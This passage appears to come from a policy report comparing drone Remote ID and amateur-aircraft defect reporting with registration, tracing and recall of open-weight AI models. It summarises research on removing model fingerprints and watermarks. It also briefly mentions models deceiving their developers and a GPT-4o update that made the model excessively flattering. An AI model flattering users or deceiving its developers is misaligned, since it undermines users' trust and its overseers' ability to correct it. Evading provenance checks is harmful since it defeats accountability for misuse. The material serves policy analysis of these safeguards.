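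The FAA first proposed sending the data over the internet to private companies for storage. After about 53,000 public comments, it chose a local broadcast by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth instead. Broadcasting protects privacy better, but nobody records the flight if no receiver is in range. The range is about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) in towns and 7 (13 kilometres) in the country, according to *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA by the research consortium ASSURE.

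Home-built drones don't need Remote ID built in. Their owners can attach a small module that broadcasts the drone's identity. Without one, they must keep the drone in sight and fly it at a site the FAA has approved, such as a club field. Britain began phasing in a similar system in January 2026 and gave owners of home-built drones until 2028 to comply.

Tyler Brennan, a drone retailer, argued that Remote ID amounted to searching people without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), because an outdoor drone flight is visible to anyone nearby. The court also relied on the rule's limits: the broadcast doesn't name the owner, the FAA had no plans to store the data, and the rule exempts indoor flights. Recreational pilots flew an average of only 94 minutes a month, so the signal revealed little about their lives. The court left open whether police might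 someday use the data unconstitutionally.

### Who complied, and whether police could use the data

The FAA delayed enforcement of Remote ID from September 2023 to March 2024 because modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for approved sites. After that, operators who didn't comply faced fines or suspension, as Flying reported. Yet in April 2025 only 139,166 of 456,169 recreational registrations, or 30.5 percent, listed Remote ID equipment. Among registrations under the rules for commercial and other non-recreational flying, 50 percent did.

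These figures don't show how many flights broke the rule, because some owners may have stopped flying or use only approved sites. The figures also leave out people who never registered. ASSURE notes that an owner can move one module between several drones, so the signal may identify the operator without showing which drone is in the air.

Police often couldn't use Remote ID signals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the tribal, state and local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. The GAO's *Drones* (2024) also found that neither the FAA nor the Department of Homeland Security had a timetable for giving police quick access to owners' details.

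By January 2026 the FAA had built a lookup tool for authorised users, and in March it showed police how to get the information. The Justice Department had chosen not to take part. GAO still listed its recommendation about Homeland Security's own app as open.

The FAA has also become stricter with offenders. Since January 2026 its staff have had to take enforcement action when a drone flight endangers the public, breaks airspace restrictions or helps someone commit another crime, rather than just educating the operator, as they might have before. In April it added a quicker process with reduced penalties for first-time offenders who admit liability for minor violations, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026), an alert from an association of airport executives. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*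 (2026) announced a proposal to let sites such as power plants apply for drone restrictions, with police using Remote ID to find violators. In November the government set up a process for agencies to coordinate equipment that detects or disables drones, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

A proposed rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight would give pilots of crewed aircraft a reason to identify themselves, because those who don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. The rule was due by 7 December but was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

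The FAA began enforcing its broadcast requirement for drones more than eight years after registration started, and police got the lookup tool even later. An AI register would also need someone able to look up an entry and act on it.

### What could identify an open model

| What to identify | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Account on a model hub | The name may be false, or the publisher may use another site |
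| The file | Hash, a short code calculated from its contents | Any change to the file changes the code |
| The base model | Publisher's declaration, or comparison of weights | Declarations are often missing, and comparison requires the weights |
| The model behind a service | Secret questions with known answers | The operator can block or remove them |
| The output | Watermark, a hidden statistical pattern | Fine-tuning can remove it, and it doesn't identify the user |

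Anyone with an email address can open an account on Hugging Face. Even an account under a false name is useful, because it links all the models one person has published there. Investigators could have contacted the few thousand uploaders of celebrity models on Civitai far more easily than everyone who downloaded them.

A hash works like a serial number that anyone can calculate. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical, so a hub can use hashes to recognise exact copies of a model it has removed. But compressing the model or changing a single weight produces a different hash.

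### Family trees and missing documents

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's base model and say whether they fine-tuned, compressed or merged it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these records to study family trees among 1.86 million models. From one generation to the next, model descriptions tended to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences often became more permissive, sometimes in breach of the original model's terms. Someone using a model several generations down could therefore be wrong about what the base model's developer allowed.

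In an earlier study, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Fewer than half of models had a card, but those that did accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. The cards usually described the model's training, but only about 17 percent covered its limitations and 15 percent its evaluation. Requiring cards would therefore change little for the most popular models unless the hub also checked their contents.

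A hub can check a declared base model by comparing its weights with those of the new model. Each layer of a model contains many units whose order is arbitrary. If two models are trained separately, the fifth unit in one has no reason to resemble the fifth in the other. A fine-tuned copy, however, normally keeps the original order. Researchers can shuffle the units of one model many times and see whether the real order matches the other model better than the shuffled ones do. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues applied this idea to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A second test still worked when someone had tried to disguise the copying.

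These tests could make a model register more accurate than the FAA's. A hub could calculate a model's ancestry when someone uploads it instead of relying on the name the publisher chose. The tests show where the weights came from, but not whether the changes made the model dangerous.

An unusual ability can sometimes reveal that a model was copied. In 2024 a Chinese team showed that Llama3-V, a model from students at Stanford, could read characters on ancient bamboo slips and made the same mistakes as the team's own model. The team had labelled that material itself and never published it. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model.

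### Fingerprints after fine-tuning

Outsiders can't compare weights if someone runs a modified model only as an online service. Developers can prepare for this by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret, meaningless question. If an unknown service gives that answer, it is probably running the developer's model. Xu and colleagues showed in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) that this worked on 11 models without affecting their normal behaviour.

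A developer can reveal a secret fingerprint question by using it, so developers need many of them. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 fingerprints to a version of Llama with 8 billion weights. The fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning, and the model worked about as well as before.

Later in 2025, Nasery and other colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods as a dishonest operator trying to hide a model's origin would. They bypassed all ten while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints can therefore help trace models modified by people who are careless or indifferent, but developers can't rely on them against a determined opponent.

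Fingerprints might still be useful in limited releases. A developer that shares weights with 50 outside testers could put a different fingerprint in each copy, then use it to identify who leaked a copy. This would deter some testers from leaking, though two who compared their copies might find the differences and remove them.

### Watermarks in text and images

A text watermark makes a model slightly favour certain words. In one common method, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each token, and the program that runs the model makes green tokens more likely. Ordinary text should be about half green. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, a detector calculates

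z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A text of 200 tokens with 140 green ones has a z of 40/√50, or about 5.7. Chance alone would produce a score that high in fewer than one in ten million texts.

But anyone running an open model can leave out the step that favours green tokens. Users could similarly switch off the watermark in Stable Diffusion, an early open image model, by deleting one line of code.

Researchers have tried training the watermark into the weights instead. Gu and colleagues did this for text in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), but fine-tuning the models on ordinary text removed the watermark. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing methods against fine-tuning, merging and compression, and found none durable.

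Partly removing a watermark can make it too weak to detect in short texts. With 70 percent green tokens, an average text needs 100 tokens to reach a z of 4, a score that about one unwatermarked text in 31,000 would reach by chance. If fine-tuning reduced the green share to 52 percent, the text would need 10,000 tokens, far more than a scam email contains.

The same has happened with image watermarks. In 2023 a team from Meta and the French institute Inria built a watermark called Stable Signature into the part of an image model that produces the final picture. The team could still identify more than 90 percent of images after cropping away nine-tenths of each one, with less than one false alarm per million. In 2024 Hu and colleagues removed the watermark by fine-tuning that part of the model, without visibly harming the pictures.

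A California law signed in October 2025 is due to ban model hubs, from January 2027, from knowingly offering image, video or audio generators that don't mark their output. That could make marking the default, which would help against people who never change the settings, but it won't stop someone from removing the mark at home. Even a surviving watermark only points to a model that thousands of people may have, so investigators would need other evidence to find the person who used it.

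### What registration could achieve

A drone has to enter shared airspace to cause most kinds of harm, and other people can detect it there. A model running on a home computer transmits nothing, and if a developer programmed it to report its use over the internet, the user could delete that feature or disconnect the machine. The reports would also be far more intrusive than Remote ID, since people use models to write private letters and ask about their health. The Brennan court relied partly on the fact that drones fly in public, but private use of a model is more like the indoor flights that the FAA exempted.

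A compulsory register of everyone who fine-tunes a model would mostly list people who chose to register. The Remote ID figures show how incomplete registration can be even when the activity is visible and violators can be fined. The register would be a poor measure of how many people modify models, and people planning harm would have every reason to stay off it.

Registration makes more sense when somebody publishes a model or offers it as a service, because other people can then see it. A hub could record the publisher, the hash, the base model and whether the publisher changed the safeguards. It could automate nearly all of this to keep up with the many new derivatives published each day. If researchers found a serious fault in a base model, the hub could find its declared and undeclared descendants and contact their publishers. Registered publishers could also rank higher in search results,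 much as the proposed drone rule would give priority to aircraft that broadcast.

### Keeping names private

Registration can keep names private. The US aircraft register has traditionally shown owners' names and addresses to anyone, though since 2025 private owners have been able to ask the FAA to withhold them. Remote ID gives better protection, because bystanders see a serial number and the FAA keeps the name. A hub could similarly show a pseudonym and reveal the person behind it only under a court order.

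But somebody must store the names, and thieves can steal them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A hub that collected documents from all its publishers would be an attractive target, and a leak could endanger any dissidents among the publishers. In the United States, a law requiring publishers to give their names could also face a constitutional challenge if courts treat weights as speech, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the First Amendment protects anonymous pamphlets.

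A hub could reduce both problems by asking most publishers only for an email address and verifying the identity of those who publish modified versions of models that tests have shown to be dangerous.

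## Reporting accidents and correcting defects

Authorities can use a register to find out whom to contact about a fault, but only after someone has found the fault. In American aviation, operators must report accidents, an agency separate from the FAA investigates them, and people who report their own mistakes get limited protection from penalties. Faults are harder to correct in amateur-built aircraft than in factory-built ones, because no manufacturer holds an approved design that the FAA can order changed.

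### What a pilot has to report

The pilot of a homebuilt has the same basic duty to report accidents as an airline. Under eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and file a written report within 10 days. As in Australia, an event counts as an accident if it involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must also immediately report some lesser events, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, and more than $25,000 of damage to other property. Until investigators take over, the operator must preserve the records and leave the wreckage alone, except to rescue people or prevent further harm.

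These definitions leave out many informative near misses. Damage limited to one engine doesn't count as substantial, and neither does damage to the landing gear or wingtips. If a badly fitted fuel line stops the engine and the aircraft glides safely back to the runway, the builder normally has nothing to report, but the NTSB will investigate if the same failure happens over a forest and the aircraft hits the trees.

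### Investigators who don't punish

The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident. It doesn't assign legal blame, and its investigators can't fine anyone. But the FAA takes part in NTSB investigations and can bring its own case against the pilot's certificate, so a pilot who talks freely still takes some risk.

Federal law also provides that "no part of a report of the Board" (the NTSB) may serve as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident (govinfo). Investigators can therefore write about causes without deciding who will pay damages.

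Under the NTSB's regulations, the protection covers the Board's findings but not its investigators' factual reports. A jury may therefore learn that a fuel line was loose, but not that the NTSB thought this caused the crash. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The other side had argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

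Manufacturers often join an investigation and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely can, according to AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*. Manufacturers know the machine best, but they also have an interest in how the report describes it.

### Reporting a mistake in confidence

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

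The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them. NASA, which has no power over their licences, therefore took over in 1976. Anyone in aviation can send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System an account of a mistake or hazard. Analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove the name, return the identifying part of the form as a receipt, and publish lessons from the reports.

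GAJSC notes that the FAA can't use a report to discipline the person who filed it, except for information about accidents and certain crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve a crime or an accident, and didn't show that the person was unfit to hold a certificate. The person must also have filed the report within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver can cover a pilot who strays into restricted airspace, but not a builder who knowingly takes a friend up during the test period.

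The waiver also affects what people report. Pilots have a strong reason to file after breaking an airspace rule, but a builder who glides home after a fuel-line failure may have broken no rule and so gains nothing by filing. The reports therefore help identify hazards but are a poor measure of how common they are.

### Targets for fatal accidents

GAJSC, the joint committee of government and industry, uses accident data to choose which causes to work on. It proposes changes to training, procedures and equipment, which its members promote. GAJSC says a working group on failures of parts other than engines recently produced 12 such proposals. One covers building and maintaining experimental aircraft, and another covers incorrectly assembled or adjusted parts.

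The committee's numerical targets put little pressure on anyone. Its fiscal 2026 target for general aviation was 0.91 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, so August's estimated rate of 0.52 could have risen by three-quarters without exceeding the target. The limit for experimental aircraft tightens when safety improves, but it is a three-year average, so several bad years would loosen it. The committee does more useful work when it regularly examines the causes of accidents and agrees on who will address them.

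### Correcting a design that nobody approved

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same approved design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding rule on what owners must inspect, repair or replace, and by when. If the work isn't done by the deadline, no one may fly the aircraft.

Directives normally cover only type-certificated aircraft and the engines and other parts installed on them. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2012) explains that the agency can extend a directive to amateur-built aircraft by saying so explicitly, for example by covering "any aircraft" with a certain engine. But a kit's manufacturer can't get the FAA to issue a directive against the kit, according to Kitplanes' *Ask the DAR*, a column by an inspector who certifies amateur-built aircraft. The manufacturer can only publish a service bulletin. Even a bulletin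 marked "mandatory" doesn't legally bind the owner of an amateur-built aircraft, although the FAA (2023) advises owners to always pay attention to them.

The yearly condition inspection puts some pressure on owners to fix defects. A mechanic who sees a crack, or knows of an ignored bulletin, can refuse to certify that the aircraft is safe. But a builder with a repairman certificate makes that judgement about their own aircraft.

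Other countries can turn a kit maker's advice into an order. On 15 August 2026, Van's Aircraft, an American kit maker, issued a bulletin about wrongly drilled bolt holes where the horizontal tail joins the fuselage. Four days later, the Light Aircraft Association's *MTD-07-2026 Issue 1* (2026) made the inspection compulsory for British owners and barred them from flying if the holes were out of position. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority writes its own directives for amateur-built aircraft. In 1982, for example, it ordered owners of Revmaster engines to replace one type of crankshaft before their next flight.

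A British incident shows why advice may not be enough to get a defect corrected. The fuel pick-up tube came loose in a Van's RV-6 and starved the engine in flight. Van's had already told owners in a bulletin to secure the assembly with locking wire, but this aircraft had no wire, according to the Light Aircraft Association's *MTD-04-2026 Issue 1* (2026). The association then required owners to check whether their aircraft had the correction.

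A correction can also prove inadequate. In 2026 the FAA warned owners of Remos light aircraft about a crash in which an elevator pushrod, part of the pitch control, had fractured. The agency had been told the aircraft already complied with the manufacturer's latest safety alert on pushrods. Investigators had not yet established the cause, but the case shows why owners need to keep reporting failures after a fix.

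### The cracked parts in Van's kits

Van's Aircraft, based in Oregon, is the largest maker of aircraft kits. By October 2023 customers had finished and flown more than 11,000 of its all-metal RV aircraft. Kitplanes' *Van's Bankruptcy* reports that its kit sales rose from 1,594 in 2019 to 3,982 in 2021. Its machines for punching rivet holes could not keep up, so from early 2022 to June 2023 it had an outside company laser-cut some parts instead.

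Builders press a dimple around many of the holes so that the rivet heads sit flush with the skin. Some laser-cut parts cracked as they did this. Customers began reporting cracks in 2022, according to AOPA's *Van's Aircraft customers hold the key*, and many later felt that the company had been slow to acknowledge them. Amateur construction helped expose the defect, because builders handled the parts one at a time and could see cracks that a closed wing would have hidden.

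Van's traced the problem to a change the supplier had made to the laser's path. The laser was supposed to finish each hole at its centre, in the waste metal, but it now paused and stopped at the edge, which overheated a small spot there. At the EAA's summer air show in 2023, Van's told customers to stop building with the parts while it tested them for 45 to 60 days, as Kitplanes' *Van's Updates Builders on Laser-Cut Parts* reported.

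The main worry was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make a crack grow. Van's Aircraft's *Laser-Cut Parts Engineering Evaluation* (2023) uses the approximation that a part's life varies inversely with the fourth power of the stress on it. Halving the stress therefore makes the part last 16 times as long (2⁴), and a defect that raised the local stress by 20 percent would cut the part's life to about 48 percent of its normal length (1/1.2⁴).

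Engineers made samples with a crack in every dimpled hole and loaded them repeatedly until they failed. An outside testing company helped design the programme and repeated some of the tests. Van's converted the results into flying hours by assuming an aircraft that spent half its time on flight training and half on continuous aerobatics. Van's also cut through every rib of an RV-10 wing in several places, and the wing still carried the highest load expected in service.

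Van's concluded that owners could keep flying, and even do aerobatics. It recommended replacing the parts in the main structure and others that might eventually fatigue, and judged the rest to be as good as punched parts. The tests were thorough, but Van's was paying for them and had a lot to lose from a bad result. A factory-built aircraft would have had a type certificate, and the FAA could have made the manufacturer justify its conclusions.

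### What owners had to do, and what it cost

In November 2023 the FAA emailed its inspectors about certifying RV aircraft that had laser-cut parts in critical structures. Van's Aircraft's *Laser Cut Parts and Certification of Aircraft* (2023) responded that owners should inspect the parts the company wanted replaced, but that the aircraft could still be certified and fly. The Light Aircraft Association had also seen no need for immediate action, and said in *Van's Aircraft laser-cut parts* (2023) that it expected to endorse the company's position.

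In June 2024, Van's Aircraft's *RV-14 Fuselage Laser-Cut Parts Remediation* (2024) told RV-14 owners to inspect the parts within 200 flying hours or at the next annual inspection, whichever came first. They had to replace a cracked part before flying again or ask Van's about another repair. If they found no cracks, they could continue with regular inspections but had to reinforce the structure by 1,000 hours, which would take about 17 years at 60 hours a year. One reinforcement involved removing both wings.

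The letter was worded as an order, but for an American owner of an amateur-built aircraft it was advice unless the aircraft's operating limitations made it binding. It referred owners to those limitations and to their local authority. It also contained a request that anyone who had sold the aircraft forward the letter to the new owner.

More than 1,800 customers had received laser-cut parts. Van's used each kit's packing date to work out which parts might be affected, and planned to send each customer an individual list. It set aside $5 million for replacements, or roughly $2,800 per customer. In December 2023 it filed for bankruptcy protection, which let it reorganise and continue trading.

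The cracked parts were only one cause. *Declaration of Clyde A. Hamstreet* (2023), a statement to the court by the company's restructuring consultant, also blames poor primer that let other kits corrode, shipping costs that had more than quadrupled, and kits sold for less than they cost to make. Hamstreet writes that many builders still distrusted all the laser-cut parts after tests had cleared most of them, and that Van's could not handle the resulting requests for replacements and cancellations. Customers with unfilled kit orders had to accept higher prices or lose their orders.

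Van's survived, and its customers got a remedy that no regulator had ordered. This was possible because Van's knew who its customers were, had records of what it had sold them and could borrow money from its founder. A hobbyist who publishes a free model usually has none of these advantages.

### Withdrawing a rocket motor

Rocketry clubs concentrate on motors because one manufacturing fault can affect a whole batch. Fliers use the NAR's Malfunctioning Engine Statistical Survey to report motors that burst, or that ejected the parachute at the wrong time or not at all. They give the manufacturer, motor type and production date, so a cluster of failures can reveal a bad batch.

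The clubs that certify motors can withdraw certification. Dealers and launch organisers then have a reason to stop supplying or flying that motor, and a safety officer can turn away a flier who already owns one. Someone who flies alone may never hear of the withdrawal. The survey can't give a failure rate by itself because it doesn't count the motors that worked, but a manufacturer's sales figures could provide a rough total.

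### Who must report an AI incident

Three laws make some AI developers report serious incidents, and all of them concentrate on companies that train very large models.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
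| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | 72 hours |

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California's list of reportable incidents is narrower and includes deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from a developer losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

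None of these laws applies to an ordinary modifier. In Europe, the duty normally applies only to modifiers who cross the one-third compute threshold, which takes far more compute than a hobbyist has. The California law counts only computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so someone who fine-tunes a huge open model at home isn't covered either.

The base-model developer must report the incidents it knows about, but it may know little about copies on other people's machines. The European code partly addresses this by asking developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, and to make it easy for modifiers and users to contact them. A modifier who discovers that a model has helped someone commit a crime can tell the developer, but doesn't have to.

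### Confidential reporting for AI

Several researchers have proposed that AI incident reporting borrow from aviation. In *How to Deal with an AI Near-Miss* (2023), Kris Shrishak argued for a system like NASA's that would collect reports of close calls as well as harm. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), recommended combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary ones and reports from the public. They also suggested an independent agency, like the NTSB, to investigate the most significant cases.

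*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, draws on computer security instead. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a central body to pass each report to every developer the flaw may affect. The central body matters for open weights because a flaw in one base model may also exist in thousands of derivatives.

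A confidential reporting system would need to be run by an organization that neither punishes people who modify models nor competes with them, and it would need staff who can reproduce a fault. It would also have to withhold some reports from publication. NASA can publish an account of a confusing runway sign, but a description of how someone got a model to help with a pathogen could teach others to do it.

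Giving people a reason to report is harder. Pilots can avoid a suspension by reporting to NASA, but most people who modify models have no licence to lose. They may instead fear a ban from a hub, a lawsuit or prosecution. A hub could promise not to ban someone who promptly reports an accidental loss of safeguards, but only legislators or courts could protect that person from a victim's lawsuit. These protections should not cover anyone who removed the safeguards on purpose, just as NASA's scheme excludes deliberate violations.

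Investigators of AI incidents would also need evidence. A pilot must preserve wreckage, and a law could similarly require people who run a modified model as a public service to keep the exact version of the model and relevant logs after a serious incident. Applying the same duty to private users would be intrusive and nearly impossible to enforce, but without it investigators may have only the harmful image or email itself to examine.

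### A model that stayed available after its withdrawal

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that Runway created with funding from Stability AI, shows how little a publisher can do after release. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train such models, contained links to child sexual abuse images. The Observatory also identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

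LAION withdrew the index at once. In August 2024 it published a corrected version that removed more than 2,000 suspect links, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The correction protected future models trained on the new index but did not change existing ones. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn too.

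That same week, Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, days after a researcher had asked why it was still there. The company said this was a planned retirement of code and models it no longer maintained. It did not call the deletion a safety recall, so the statement contained no warning for people who already had the model.

Copies were soon easy to find. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* calls the copy it describes a mirror of the deleted page, and people could still download that copy in August 2026. On the site's forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for access to the missing original to fine-tune it, and another user replied with the address of a copy.

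People have also organised the copying of models. The archivists who moved Civitai's banned models of real people to Hugging Face gave them dull names such as "Test model". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the archivists built a separate website where users could enter a deleted model's old address or hash to find the new copy.

### Recalls, warnings and corrected versions

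A full recall would take every copy of a model out of use. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can come close to this. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and within days began replacing it with the earlier version, without users having to do anything. The publisher of an open model can replace the copies it hosts, but it needs other people's cooperation to replace the rest.

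Warnings are more practical. A hub can post a notice on the model's page and contact the publishers of models derived from it, but it may not know who downloaded the model. Van's could send each customer a list of suspect parts because it had a sales record for every kit. A developer could reach some downloaders by inviting them to subscribe to safety notices, without making them identify themselves.

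Releasing a corrected version works best when the fault harms the people using the model. A business whose model writes insecure code or leaks customers' information will probably want the new weights. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old weights may still have to repeat that work, because it doesn't automatically carry over to the new ones. The developer could make this easier by publishing a small patch, along with tests that show whether it works on a modified model.

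If a model's defect is that it helps people commit crimes, criminals will keep the old version when a corrected one is released, so the developer may do more good by helping to protect the targets. A software company that learns how an open model can be used to attack its product can fix the product, which protects customers against every copy of the model. There is no comparable fix for a person once someone has trained a model to reproduce their face.
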